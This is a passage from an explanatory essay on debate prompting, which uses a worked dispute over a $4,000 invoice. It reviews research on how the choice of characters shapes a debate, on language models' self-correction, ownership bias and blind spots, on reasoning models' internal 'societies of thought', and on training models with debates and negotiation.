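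Li and colleagues also asked 120 members of university debate teams to rate the debates without knowing who had written them. The judges rated GPT-5.4 slightly higher than the human debaters for clarity of values, at 6.01 against 5.77 on a seven-point scale. They rated human debates highest for focus, and picked the human debate as more focused in 74% of direct comparisons.

The risk in debate prompting is that every character appeals to a bit of everything. If Walter praises fairness in each speech and Ines keeps worrying about the owner's cash, the transcript will mention many values but contain little conflict between them. The prompt's writer could counter this by stating what each character is willing to give up, although Li and colleagues didn't test such instructions.

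The AI debates were also more stable from speech to speech, scoring 0.92 to 0.95 compared with 0.83 for people. GPT-5.4's drift was close to the human figure of 0.21, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.05. Low drift could mean that a speaker keeps the same values while changing its conclusions, as Walter does, or that it repeats itself and ignores the other side, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

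### Who chooses the cast

Characters rarely raise points that their values give them no reason to raise, so the choice of characters largely determines which considerations can appear in the debate. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a short account of ADEPT, Zohny writes that certain injustices may never surface if a panel lacks an indigenous health advocate. In the invoice case, neither Ines nor Walter mentions the supplier's clerk, who might lose their job over the mistake. A third character who cared about the clerk could have asked for a discreet correction.

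Characters can speak up for people who aren't in the debate. Walter brings up the employees' wages, and when the care ethicist left Zohny's panel, the virtue ethicist made more of the arguments about trust. So leaving out a character doesn't completely rule out a consideration, but it can still have a large effect. In Zohny's panels, the legal case against moving ventilators became central only when the cast included a lawyer, even though the same model wrote both panels and presumably had as much information about English law for the first as for the second.

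The cast also determines how much weight each consideration gets. If two characters have nearly the same values, those values count twice in a vote. The list of options limits what the characters can choose. In Zohny's first panel, the nurse and the disability-rights advocate both proposed their own protocols, but the ballot contained only the four original rules.

Human committees have the same problem, and they usually meet with only one set of members. A simulated panel is easy to run again, which makes several remedies possible.

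The user can let the model choose the cast, as Solo Performance Prompting and Town Hall Debate Prompting do. The model may think of people the user forgot, and the user can't rig the debate as easily by picking weak opponents. But a model that wouldn't think of the clerk while writing arguments may not think of the clerk while choosing characters either. Zohny suggests that the software look for gaps in the debate and propose an extra character, and that a person decide whether to add it. This leaves a person responsible for the cast but requires at least one more debate.

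Rotating the cast shows whether the verdict depends on a particular character, but it can take many debates. Zohny's eight characters could form 28 different panels of six, and running each panel ten times to separate the effect of the cast from chance would take 280 debates. Leaving out one character at a time would need only eight panels of seven, or 80 debates. If the panels disagree, someone still has to decide which to follow. Rotation also can't show whether a character who was never in the pool would have changed the verdict.

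Zohny proposes asking ethicists, clinicians, legal experts and policymakers to check whether the characters are fair to the people or theories they represent. These outside reviewers would probably object to a description that equates disagreeableness with immorality, and they might notice that somebody is missing. However, their time is expensive, and choosing them raises the selection problem again. Their approval of a description also doesn't guarantee what the model will write from it. Zohny's care ethicist, for example, supported its claims with inaccurate citations.

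The characters can also be based on a sample of real people. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built profiles of 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. When a model answered the same survey from a person's profile, its answers matched the person's general leaning 90.8% of the time. This mostly shows that the profiles preserved the answers used to write them. The match was weakest for economic values, at 78.5%, which would be a drawback in a dispute about money.

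A random sample keeps the user from choosing the individuals and can represent common views in proportion. But it may leave out the people a decision affects most, since a small sample of the public could easily include no nurses or people with disabilities. For a decision as small as the invoice, an easier precaution is to include a character for each person who could lose from the verdict, and to publish the cast with the verdict so that others can point out who is missing.

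## Why a debate may let a model revise what it has said

In the invented debate about the invoice, Walter took back his main claim, whereas the invented chain of thought never questioned the same argument. The case for debate prompting is largely that real models behave this way too, and reverse themselves more readily in a dialogue than in a single voice. The argument has five steps:

1. A model's earlier output is part of the input for what it writes next.
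2. Once the model has written a verdict, text that supports the verdict becomes the likely continuation.
3. In a debate, the likely continuation of one speaker's claim is another speaker's objection.
4. The model's errors therefore meet a challenge more often in a debate than in a single line of reasoning.
5. The model has those challenges in its input when it decides, so it can decide better.

The experiments below tested single steps of this section's argument, mostly by asking a model the same question twice or by having separate copies of a model debate. None of them had one model write a whole debate between characters.

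### How earlier text affects later text

A left-to-right language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so what it has already written can affect what it writes next. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes a study in which a GPT model expressed more positive views of Vladimir Putin when its input already contained positive text about him. Lehr, one of the researchers, says that next-token prediction could explain this, but not why the effect was much larger when the model had a sense of agency.

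A model can also read its own answer and reject it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even, then showed it an earlier answer and asked for a final one. The model changed the earlier answer in 8.8% of trials when it was the model's own, which was always right, and in 74.5% when the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one. Both averages include trials in which the model also received advice, some of it bad. The model was evidently checking the earlier answer against the question, at least when the question was this easy.

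### What happens after an early verdict

The 2021 web guide warned against early verdicts because a model that states its answer first will probably just rationalise it afterwards, which doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right. The guide recommended opening with a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices".

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) calls a similar problem "degeneration of thought". By its definition, a model that has become confident in an answer can't produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even if the answer is wrong. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about how many times circle A turns as it rolls once around the outside of circle B without slipping, if A has a third of B's radius. The model divided B's circumference by A's and answered three. When it had to reflect on this,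 it wrote that it had understood the problem, used the right formula and calculated correctly, and it repeated its answer. The correct answer is four, because travelling around B gives A one extra turn.

Liang and colleagues also had models reflect on their own answers for five rounds, and found by hand-checking that each round seldom disagreed with the one before. But a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly would also keep repeating a wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that commitment to the first answer caused the repetition.

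The main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of commitment. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then asked for a final choice, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". In most trials they also gave it a recommendation from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Without a recommendation, it never changed an answer it was shown. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new evidence.

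The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed its answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) found a related "ownership bias" in six recent models. The models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

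The second step of the argument therefore needs a correction. The model supports an earlier verdict partly because it treats the verdict as its own, and not only because the verdict appears in the text. This could favour debate prompting, since the model may give up a claim more easily if it treats the claim as Walter's rather than its own.

### Objections on cue

In novels, plays and court transcripts, when one opponent makes a claim, the other usually objects. A model trained on such texts should therefore continue a debate the same way. The invoice prompt also includes an instruction for each character to answer the other's last point.

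Instructions to disagree worked well in Liang and colleagues' study. Two copies of a model took affirmative and negative sides, and the prompt for the negative side told it to disagree. On a translation task, the two sides' versions scored 49.7 out of 100 for diversity, compared with 19.3 for a model's first version and its own revision. When a stricter prompt told both sides to disagree on every point, they disagreed 98.8% of the time.

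An objection that the prompt guarantees is no evidence that the claim is wrong. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the claim is wrong, after an objection = odds before × P(objection | claim is wrong) / P(objection | claim is right)

If Ines objects to nearly everything, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, so only the content of her objection can help. She can point out a real flaw in a false claim, but to object to a true one she has to exaggerate or make something up. The third step is useful only if the model writes better objections to false claims than to true ones and can tell the difference when it decides. Liang and colleagues found that constant disagreement did not produce the best translations. They suspect that it makes debaters focus on winning.

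Asking for a debate can also affect the opening speech. The invoice prompt specifies that characters will object and concede, so the model might give Walter a weaker case than it would make in its own voice. Perhaps it called the $4,000 a gain only because Ines needed something to correct. A tester who counted revisions would then credit the debate with fixing an error that the debate had caused. It is safer to compare the final verdicts with the answers the model gives without a debate.

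### Whether a debate exposes more errors

Liang and colleagues made that comparison. In their debates, a third copy of the model acted as judge and could end the debate as soon as it accepted an answer. In the circle puzzle, the negative side pointed out the extra turn, and the judge accepted four as the answer.

In a test of 200 arithmetic puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% with an ordinary prompt, 27.5% with self-reflection, 28.0% with chain-of-thought, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 solved 51.0% without debate.

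The translation task used Chinese sentences that are easy to misread. One literally describes "eating up" an enemy division but means destroying it. GPT-4 translated it literally, as did GPT-3.5 with and without self-reflection, but the debate arrived at "eliminate". On 200 sentences with ambiguous words like this, professional translators gave the debate's translations an average of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for GPT-3.5 with self-reflection, 3.41 for GPT-4 and 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone.

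Both models are now long out of date. On the arithmetic puzzles, the debates generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing. But self-reflection generated 1.83 times as many and gained very little, which suggests that length wasn't the whole explanation.

A more direct test of whether models overlook their own errors comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. If a user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will typically correct it. If the model's own reply already contains that statement, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

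blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. At that rate, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies.

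A debate would reduce the blind spot if the model treated a character's speech as somebody else's. But in debate prompting, the model writes Walter's speech inside its own reply, which is where Tsui's models missed errors. Tsui changed only the label that marks a passage as the user's or the model's, and draws conclusions only about that label. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that describing an answer as another model's can be enough for a model to treat it as somebody else's. Neither study used fictional speakers. A researcher could test their effect by planting the same error in a user's message, in a plain reply and in Walter's speech, and counting how often the model corrects it in each place.

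If the label matters, users have a reason to split the debate into separate calls and put Walter's speech in a user message when the model writes Ines's reply. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot this way. The proof that separate calls can be equivalent to a single conversation wouldn't apply, because relabelling the speech changes the model's input.

The wording of a debate may help even if the label doesn't change. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in a model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Ines's replies would often begin with such words. If one word provides most of the benefit, though, a debate uses far more text than necessary. A fair test should therefore include a chain of thought with "Wait" inserted before the verdict.

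Models also catch planted errors more easily than their own. Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. The models may be unable to recognise many of the others in any setting, in which case Ines would miss them too.

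Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After an error in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, or 90.2% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, reached the right answer 90.8% of the time without the added word. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since the texts used to train reasoning models contain many corrections and ordinary training sets contain almost none. The leading models are now reasoning models, so they may already make many of the revisions that a debate is meant to encourage.

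### When the criticism is wrong

A good objection can improve the verdict, but a bad one can overturn an answer that was right. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of its answer and that an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

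and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model only 37% sure, and it would switch. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect, at 1.1 times the correct amount.

Even when the researchers described the adviser as no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%. Seeing its first answer made it less likely to switch, but after accounting for this effect, the researchers found that it gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have. A model writes Ines's objections itself, but if it reacts to them in a similar way, a forceful speech could lead it to abandon a correct claim.

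The judges in Liang and colleagues' debates also tended to side with the critic, who argued the negative side. In 200 debates between copies of GPT-3.5, the judge chose the negative side 104 times and the affirmative side 87 times, with 9 ties. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the count was 124 to 67 in favor of the negative side. Liang and colleagues think this preference improved the results, because the affirmative side tends to get hard questions wrong and the negative side can then correct it. On easier questions, the same preference would replace more right answers with wrong ones.

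A character's expressions of certainty are also a poor guide. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens are a better guide to whether the answer is right. If Walter says he is certain, the model should probably not give his argument extra weight when it decides.

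### The condition for a gain

Whether a debate raises accuracy depends on how often it helps and how often it does harm. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first, c the chance that the debate corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it overturns a right one. The model keeps a(1 − h) of its right answers and gains (1 − a)c new ones, so

final accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

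Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)c − ah. Accuracy rises only if

c > h × a / (1 − a), or equivalently a < c / (c + h)

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) used the same two rates to analyse self-correction, with 1 − h as the "confidence level" and c as the "critique score". Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula is exact for any fixed set of questions, because it only counts answers that changed.

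Suppose that c is 0.3 and h is 0.1. For every 100 questions, a weak model and a strong model would fare as follows:

| First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 72% |
| 90% | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 84% |

In both rows, the criticism is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. It still lowers the strong model's accuracy, because that model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. The break-even point is an accuracy of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. For criticism to help a model that starts at 95%, c would have to be more than 19 times h.

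The puzzles Liang and colleagues chose were therefore very favourable to debate. GPT-3.5 got only 26% of them right before debating, so a debate could raise the score even if it corrected wrong answers at just over a third of the rate at which it overturned right ones.

An experiment with GPT-4 by Huang and colleagues shows the opposite situation. The model first solved 191 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, but after one round of self-correction it had only 183 right. Since only 9 answers were wrong to begin with, Reitich calculates that the model overturned at least 8 right answers and at most 17. When the researchers instead used the answer key to let the model revise only wrong answers, the score rose to 195. Outside a test there is no answer key, but a user can try to approximate one by starting a debate only when the first answer looks doubtful, as Fan, Yoon and Ji's iMAD attempts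 to do.

More rounds don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the two rates repeatedly and assumes that they stay constant. Accuracy moves towards c / (c + h), and the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − c − h in each round. In the example above, the weak model would go from 70% to 72% to 73.2%, and the strong one from 90% to 84% to 80.4%. Both would approach 75%. Real debates may not follow this curve, but Liang and colleagues also found that extra rounds did harm. With a fixed number of rounds, translation quality was highest after the first round, and it was higher still when the judge decided when to stop.

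### Why strong models don't always lose

The worked example gives both models the same values of c and h, but real models differ in both. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 started at 83.8%. After reading a Mistral model's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When the Mistral model read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and replaced only 10 of its 173 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The Mistral model had more wrong answers to correct, and it was also reading better solutions.

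Strong models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of those made by a stronger DeepSeek model. A model can often catch an arithmetic slip by checking its work, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it needs a new approach. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection. DeepSeek corrected about 20% in the first round and almost none after that. If it had corrected 20% of its remaining errors in every round, it would have corrected about 49% in total, so a constant correction rate c was a poor assumption here.

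A strong model, however, may be much less likely to abandon a right answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five more recent models answer questions and then review and revise their own answers. The table gives values of c and h derived from some of their results.

| Task | Model | First accuracy | c | h | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
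| Logic formulas | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 65.0% |
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 0.74 | 0.00 | 93.6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34.5% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 85.1% |
| Expert-level multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 35.4% |

On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro started with much higher accuracy than Claude Haiku 4.5 and still improved slightly, because it overturned so few of its right answers. With Haiku's rates, its accuracy would have dropped from 84% to about 55%. Given Gemini's starting accuracy and its value of c, self-correction raises accuracy only if h stays below about 0.05. Here the model reviewed its answer in a single voice and could approve it. A debate prompt that requires an objection to every claim might push h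 above that limit.

The type of task matters too. In the logic task, models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which is hard to do but easy to check, and none overturned right answers on more than 2.1% of the formulas. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that self-correction helped more where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65).

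A model can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words on the board. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its clues, it replaced about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models didn't do this. Telling a model to concede when an objection succeeds could have a similar effect if the model judges almost every objection successful.

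In the invoice example, the gain condition applies only to factual claims, such as whether the firm still owes the $4,000. If Walter agreed to put candour ahead of the owner's interests, nobody could classify the change as a correction or an error, because a value choice has no reference answer to check it against. A user can still check whether the model gives in too easily by running the debate several times with each character speaking first. If the verdict usually goes to whoever speaks last, the model is probably responding more to the latest criticism than to the reasons behind it.

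## Reasoning models that already argue with themselves

The case for debate prompting depends on the assumption that a model working alone seldom checks its own claims. That may not hold for reasoning models, which had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. A reasoning model that handles the invoice may check, without being prompted, whether the firm still owes the money. If so, a debate between Ines and Walter may only make the output longer.

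### Conversation inside a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do well because their chains of thought simulate an exchange between several perspectives. They collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. They mainly compared two reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built on the same base: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests but not to reason at length, so the researchers prompted them to reason before answering. All four models are now old.

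Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each chain of thought and counted four behaviours:

- Questioning: the text asks something and then answers it.
- Shift of perspective: the text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict: the text disagrees with or corrects something earlier, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: the text combines conflicting views into one.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning model in each pair displayed a behaviour more than once. Both models worked on the same problems, and the figures are adjusted for text length.

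| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict | No figure in the main text | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because instruction-tuned models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters all scored low. The behaviours were also more common on hard problems, such as graduate-level science questions, than on simple logic. In a creative task to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", DeepSeek-R1 tried a version with the word "deep-seated", then objected that the original contained no such idea. DeepSeek-V3 raised hardly any objections to its own suggestions.

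Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain of thought contained, divided the text among them, and described each voice's personality and expertise. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a LessWrong post, gives averages read from a chart of 2.9 voices for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. The voices in reasoning models varied more in expertise and in most personality traits, especially agreeableness and neuroticism.

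To check these labels, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in two-person debates and 69% in four-person debates. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini can recognise one person who keeps changing their mind, which is the obvious alternative description of a chain of thought. According to the LessWrong post, the personality scores were also less well validated than the speaker counts.

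### Strengthening one internal feature

Reasoning models could be more accurate for some other reason and merely happen to write in a conversational style. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the style from inside a model and measured what happened to accuracy. At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks this list down into "features", each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. The experiment had four steps:

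1. Kim and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its middle layers.
2. For each feature, they collected about 50 passages in which it was active, and a second model judged which passages came from conversations.
3. Among the features that appeared mostly in conversation and near the start of a sentence, they chose one that marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". About 66% of its passages were conversational.
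4. They had the model solve 1,024 arithmetic puzzles while they added or subtracted this feature at every token.

The last step adds s × d to the internal activity h, where d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the change. In each puzzle, the model had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Strength s | Puzzles solved |
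|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled accuracy, while weakening it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. At +10 the model also showed all four conversational behaviours more often, and it checked a result against the target 5.8 more times per puzzle. Strengths of −15 and +15 hurt accuracy, and Kim and colleagues left those settings out of the main analysis.

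A control experiment strengthened 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Average accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the conversational features than with the others. This supports a small general benefit from conversational features. The surprise feature raised accuracy by 27.7 points, so most of its effect must come from something more specific than a conversational style.

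One possible explanation for the gain in accuracy is persistence. Kim and colleagues show the model trying to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one short paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers not in the puzzle. With the feature strengthened, it tried one combination after another, often starting with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). They adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours but not when they reported accuracy, so part of the gain may come from a longer search. Tsui's experiment, in which the single word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot, is consistent with this explanation.

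The LessWrong post also raises the possibility that the feature increases both conversation and accuracy through some third process, without the conversation itself helping. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, about a fifth of the feature's effect comes through checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, and the rest is direct. This split depends on an assumed causal structure, which the model can't prove.

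### Starting from dialogue or from monologue

Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversation appears when training doesn't reward it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without instruction tuning, on the same kind of puzzle for 250 steps, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questioning and conflict became more frequent. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model learned to drop one approach for another without learning to combine them. This may be because there is nothing to gain from compromise on a puzzle with a checkable answer.

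A further experiment compared two starting points for the reward training. A larger Qwen model wrote dialogues and monologues that correctly solved the same 600 puzzles. Each dialogue had two to four speakers, such as an "extrovert mathematician" and an "analytical engineer", who corrected one another and reached a consensus. One copy of the small model learned to imitate the dialogues and another the monologues. Both copies then went through the reward training.

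After 40 training steps, the dialogue model solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue model 28%. A model with neither preparation solved 6%, according to the LessWrong post. The two prepared Qwen models eventually reached almost the same accuracy, so the dialogue mainly saved training time. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue model had reached 40% by step 150, while the monologue model had levelled off at around 18%.

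This is the paper's best evidence for dialogue, because both sets of texts covered the same puzzles. It is also the paper's closest match to debate prompting, since one model writes every speaker's lines and then a joint answer. But the texts may have differed in more than the number of speakers. In the printed examples, a speaker in the dialogue stops to recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. Tsui traced self-correction to training texts that contain corrections. A third set of texts, made up of monologues with as many mistakes and corrections as the dialogues, would show whether having several speakers matters.

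Kim and colleagues also found that preparing a model with puzzle dialogues helped it learn to spot false political headlines. They compared this model only with an unprepared one, so monologues might have helped just as much. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes a more cautious claim than the January version. It says that conversational preparation speeds up learning compared with base models, and no longer mentions the comparison with monologue.

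### Voices without opposed values

Even if conversation improves reasoning, the "voices" may not be anything like characters. The LessWrong post lists three explanations that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, it may represent several reasoners internally and switch between them, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that reads like a conversation. Kim and colleagues don't take a side on whether a chain of thought is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. The wider question of what chains of thought reveal is also unsettled. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the writer admits to "intellectual whiplash" over it.

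For debate prompting, a more important difference is that the voices share a goal. In a chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices, including a planner and a sceptical checker, all trying to find the correct answer. Like the panel of experts who all serve the owner, such voices could argue over whether the $4,000 is a gain or a debt and never ask what the firm owes a stranger.

The training gives little reason to expect otherwise, because reinforcement learning of this kind rewards answers that a program can check, and a value choice has no such answer. It can teach a model to look for mistakes without teaching it to speak for everyone a decision affects. If so, debate prompting helps a reasoning model less on factual questions than on value choices, where the prompt adds an advocate the model might have left out. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because all their problems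 have right answers or fixed instructions to follow.

### Training models on debates

A model can also be trained on debates, so that it needs no special prompt later. For *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) took 21,000 questions with answers and had GPT-4o write the thinking that precedes each answer in five formats. One was a free monologue, and another was a "self-debate" between a proposition and an opposition, which averaged 24 turns. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on each format. The table shows how often, in percent, a judging model preferred the trained models' answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length.

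| Test and format | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, no thinking | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.5 | 40.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, monologue | 24.7 | 25.3 | 44.7 | 47.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, self-debate | 22.0 | 34.6 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| Arena-Hard, no thinking | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Arena-Hard, monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Arena-Hard, self-debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |

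Self-debate beat monologue only in the 7B model, where monologue did unusually badly. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, self-debate did worse than no thinking in the 7B and 14B models. At 32B the two formats differed by one point, or about five requests.

These results count against debate as a general-purpose format, but the debates were a poor sample. GPT-4o wrote them knowing the answer and under instructions to steer the discussion towards it. The transcripts therefore justify a conclusion fixed in advance, and a model that imitates them learns to stage objections that never change the outcome. The monologues had the same defect, but it may do more harm in debate, which depends on real opposition.

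Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoided this problem by rewarding correct answers. Their model solves a mathematics problem several times, then reads two of its solutions, which often disagree, and answers again. Training rewards both rounds, so the model has to learn when to change its answer and when to keep it.

They also explain why an untrained model might gain nothing from debate. Let p be the weight that one copy of a model gives to the right answer, as a share of its total belief. Let S be the total weight of evidence behind its beliefs and C the weight that a round of debate adds. If the other copies are on average equally well informed, then

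expected new p = p + δ / (S + C)

Here δ measures how much more the copy's own criticism favours the right answer than its existing belief does. If the copies only count one another's answers, δ is zero and the expected belief does not change. Suppose that p is 0.6, S is 10 and C is 6, of which criticism supplies 2. Criticism that only echoed the existing belief would give 1.2 of those 2 units to the right answer. If the criticism instead gives 1.6, δ is 0.4 and p rises to 0.625. In the next round S is 16, so the same δ adds only 0.018, and further rounds add less and less even when the criticism is good.

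The experiments fit this account. After ordinary reinforcement learning, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests by majority vote, and 53.6% after a round of debate. After self-debate training, they averaged 56.7% by majority vote and 61.6% after debate. A single copy answering alone also improved, from 52.7% to 56.3%. The self-debate runs added a second set of responses for each problem, so some of the improvement may come from more training. Still, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning benefited from debate only after it was trained to judge conflicting solutions.

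Training a model on debate doesn't always require an answer key. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026, first released in 2025), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues had three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the majority's final answer. After training, a single copy of Llama-8B scored 77.4% on grade-school mathematics, up from 57.9%. The same training method gave smaller gains in all eight combinations of model and test when it used votes from a single round, with no exchange between the copies. However, a different method that used single-round votes did slightly better than debate for the smallest model.

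Part of the improvement came from giving readable answers more often. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the smallest model at first often failed to produce a readable answer. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the limit. The method also treats the majority answer as right, which is a more basic concern for value choices. Copies of a model have some tendency to agree on the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but in the invoice case they would agree on whatever the model already leans towards, and the training would strengthen that lean.

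### Training opposed characters to negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, used characters more like Ines and Walter. They wrote 25 pairs of opposed characters, such as one who wants to minimise cost and one who wants to maximise quality. They also generated 1,100 dilemmas, from allocating a ventilator to dealing with a colleague who takes credit for others' ideas. Two copies of Qwen3-14B played the characters in separate calls and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. A judging model decided whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5, with 0 for failing to agree. Training then updated the model on the speeches, not the final summary, to make high-scoring negotiations more likely.

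During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A second judge compared the trained model's resolutions with the original model's on 100 new dilemmas. Excluding cases where the order of presentation changed its preference, the judge preferred the trained model 63% of the time when the models sampled their speeches at random, and 57% when they always chose the most likely token. A version trained on the same goal without negotiation won only about 40% of comparisons with the original model.

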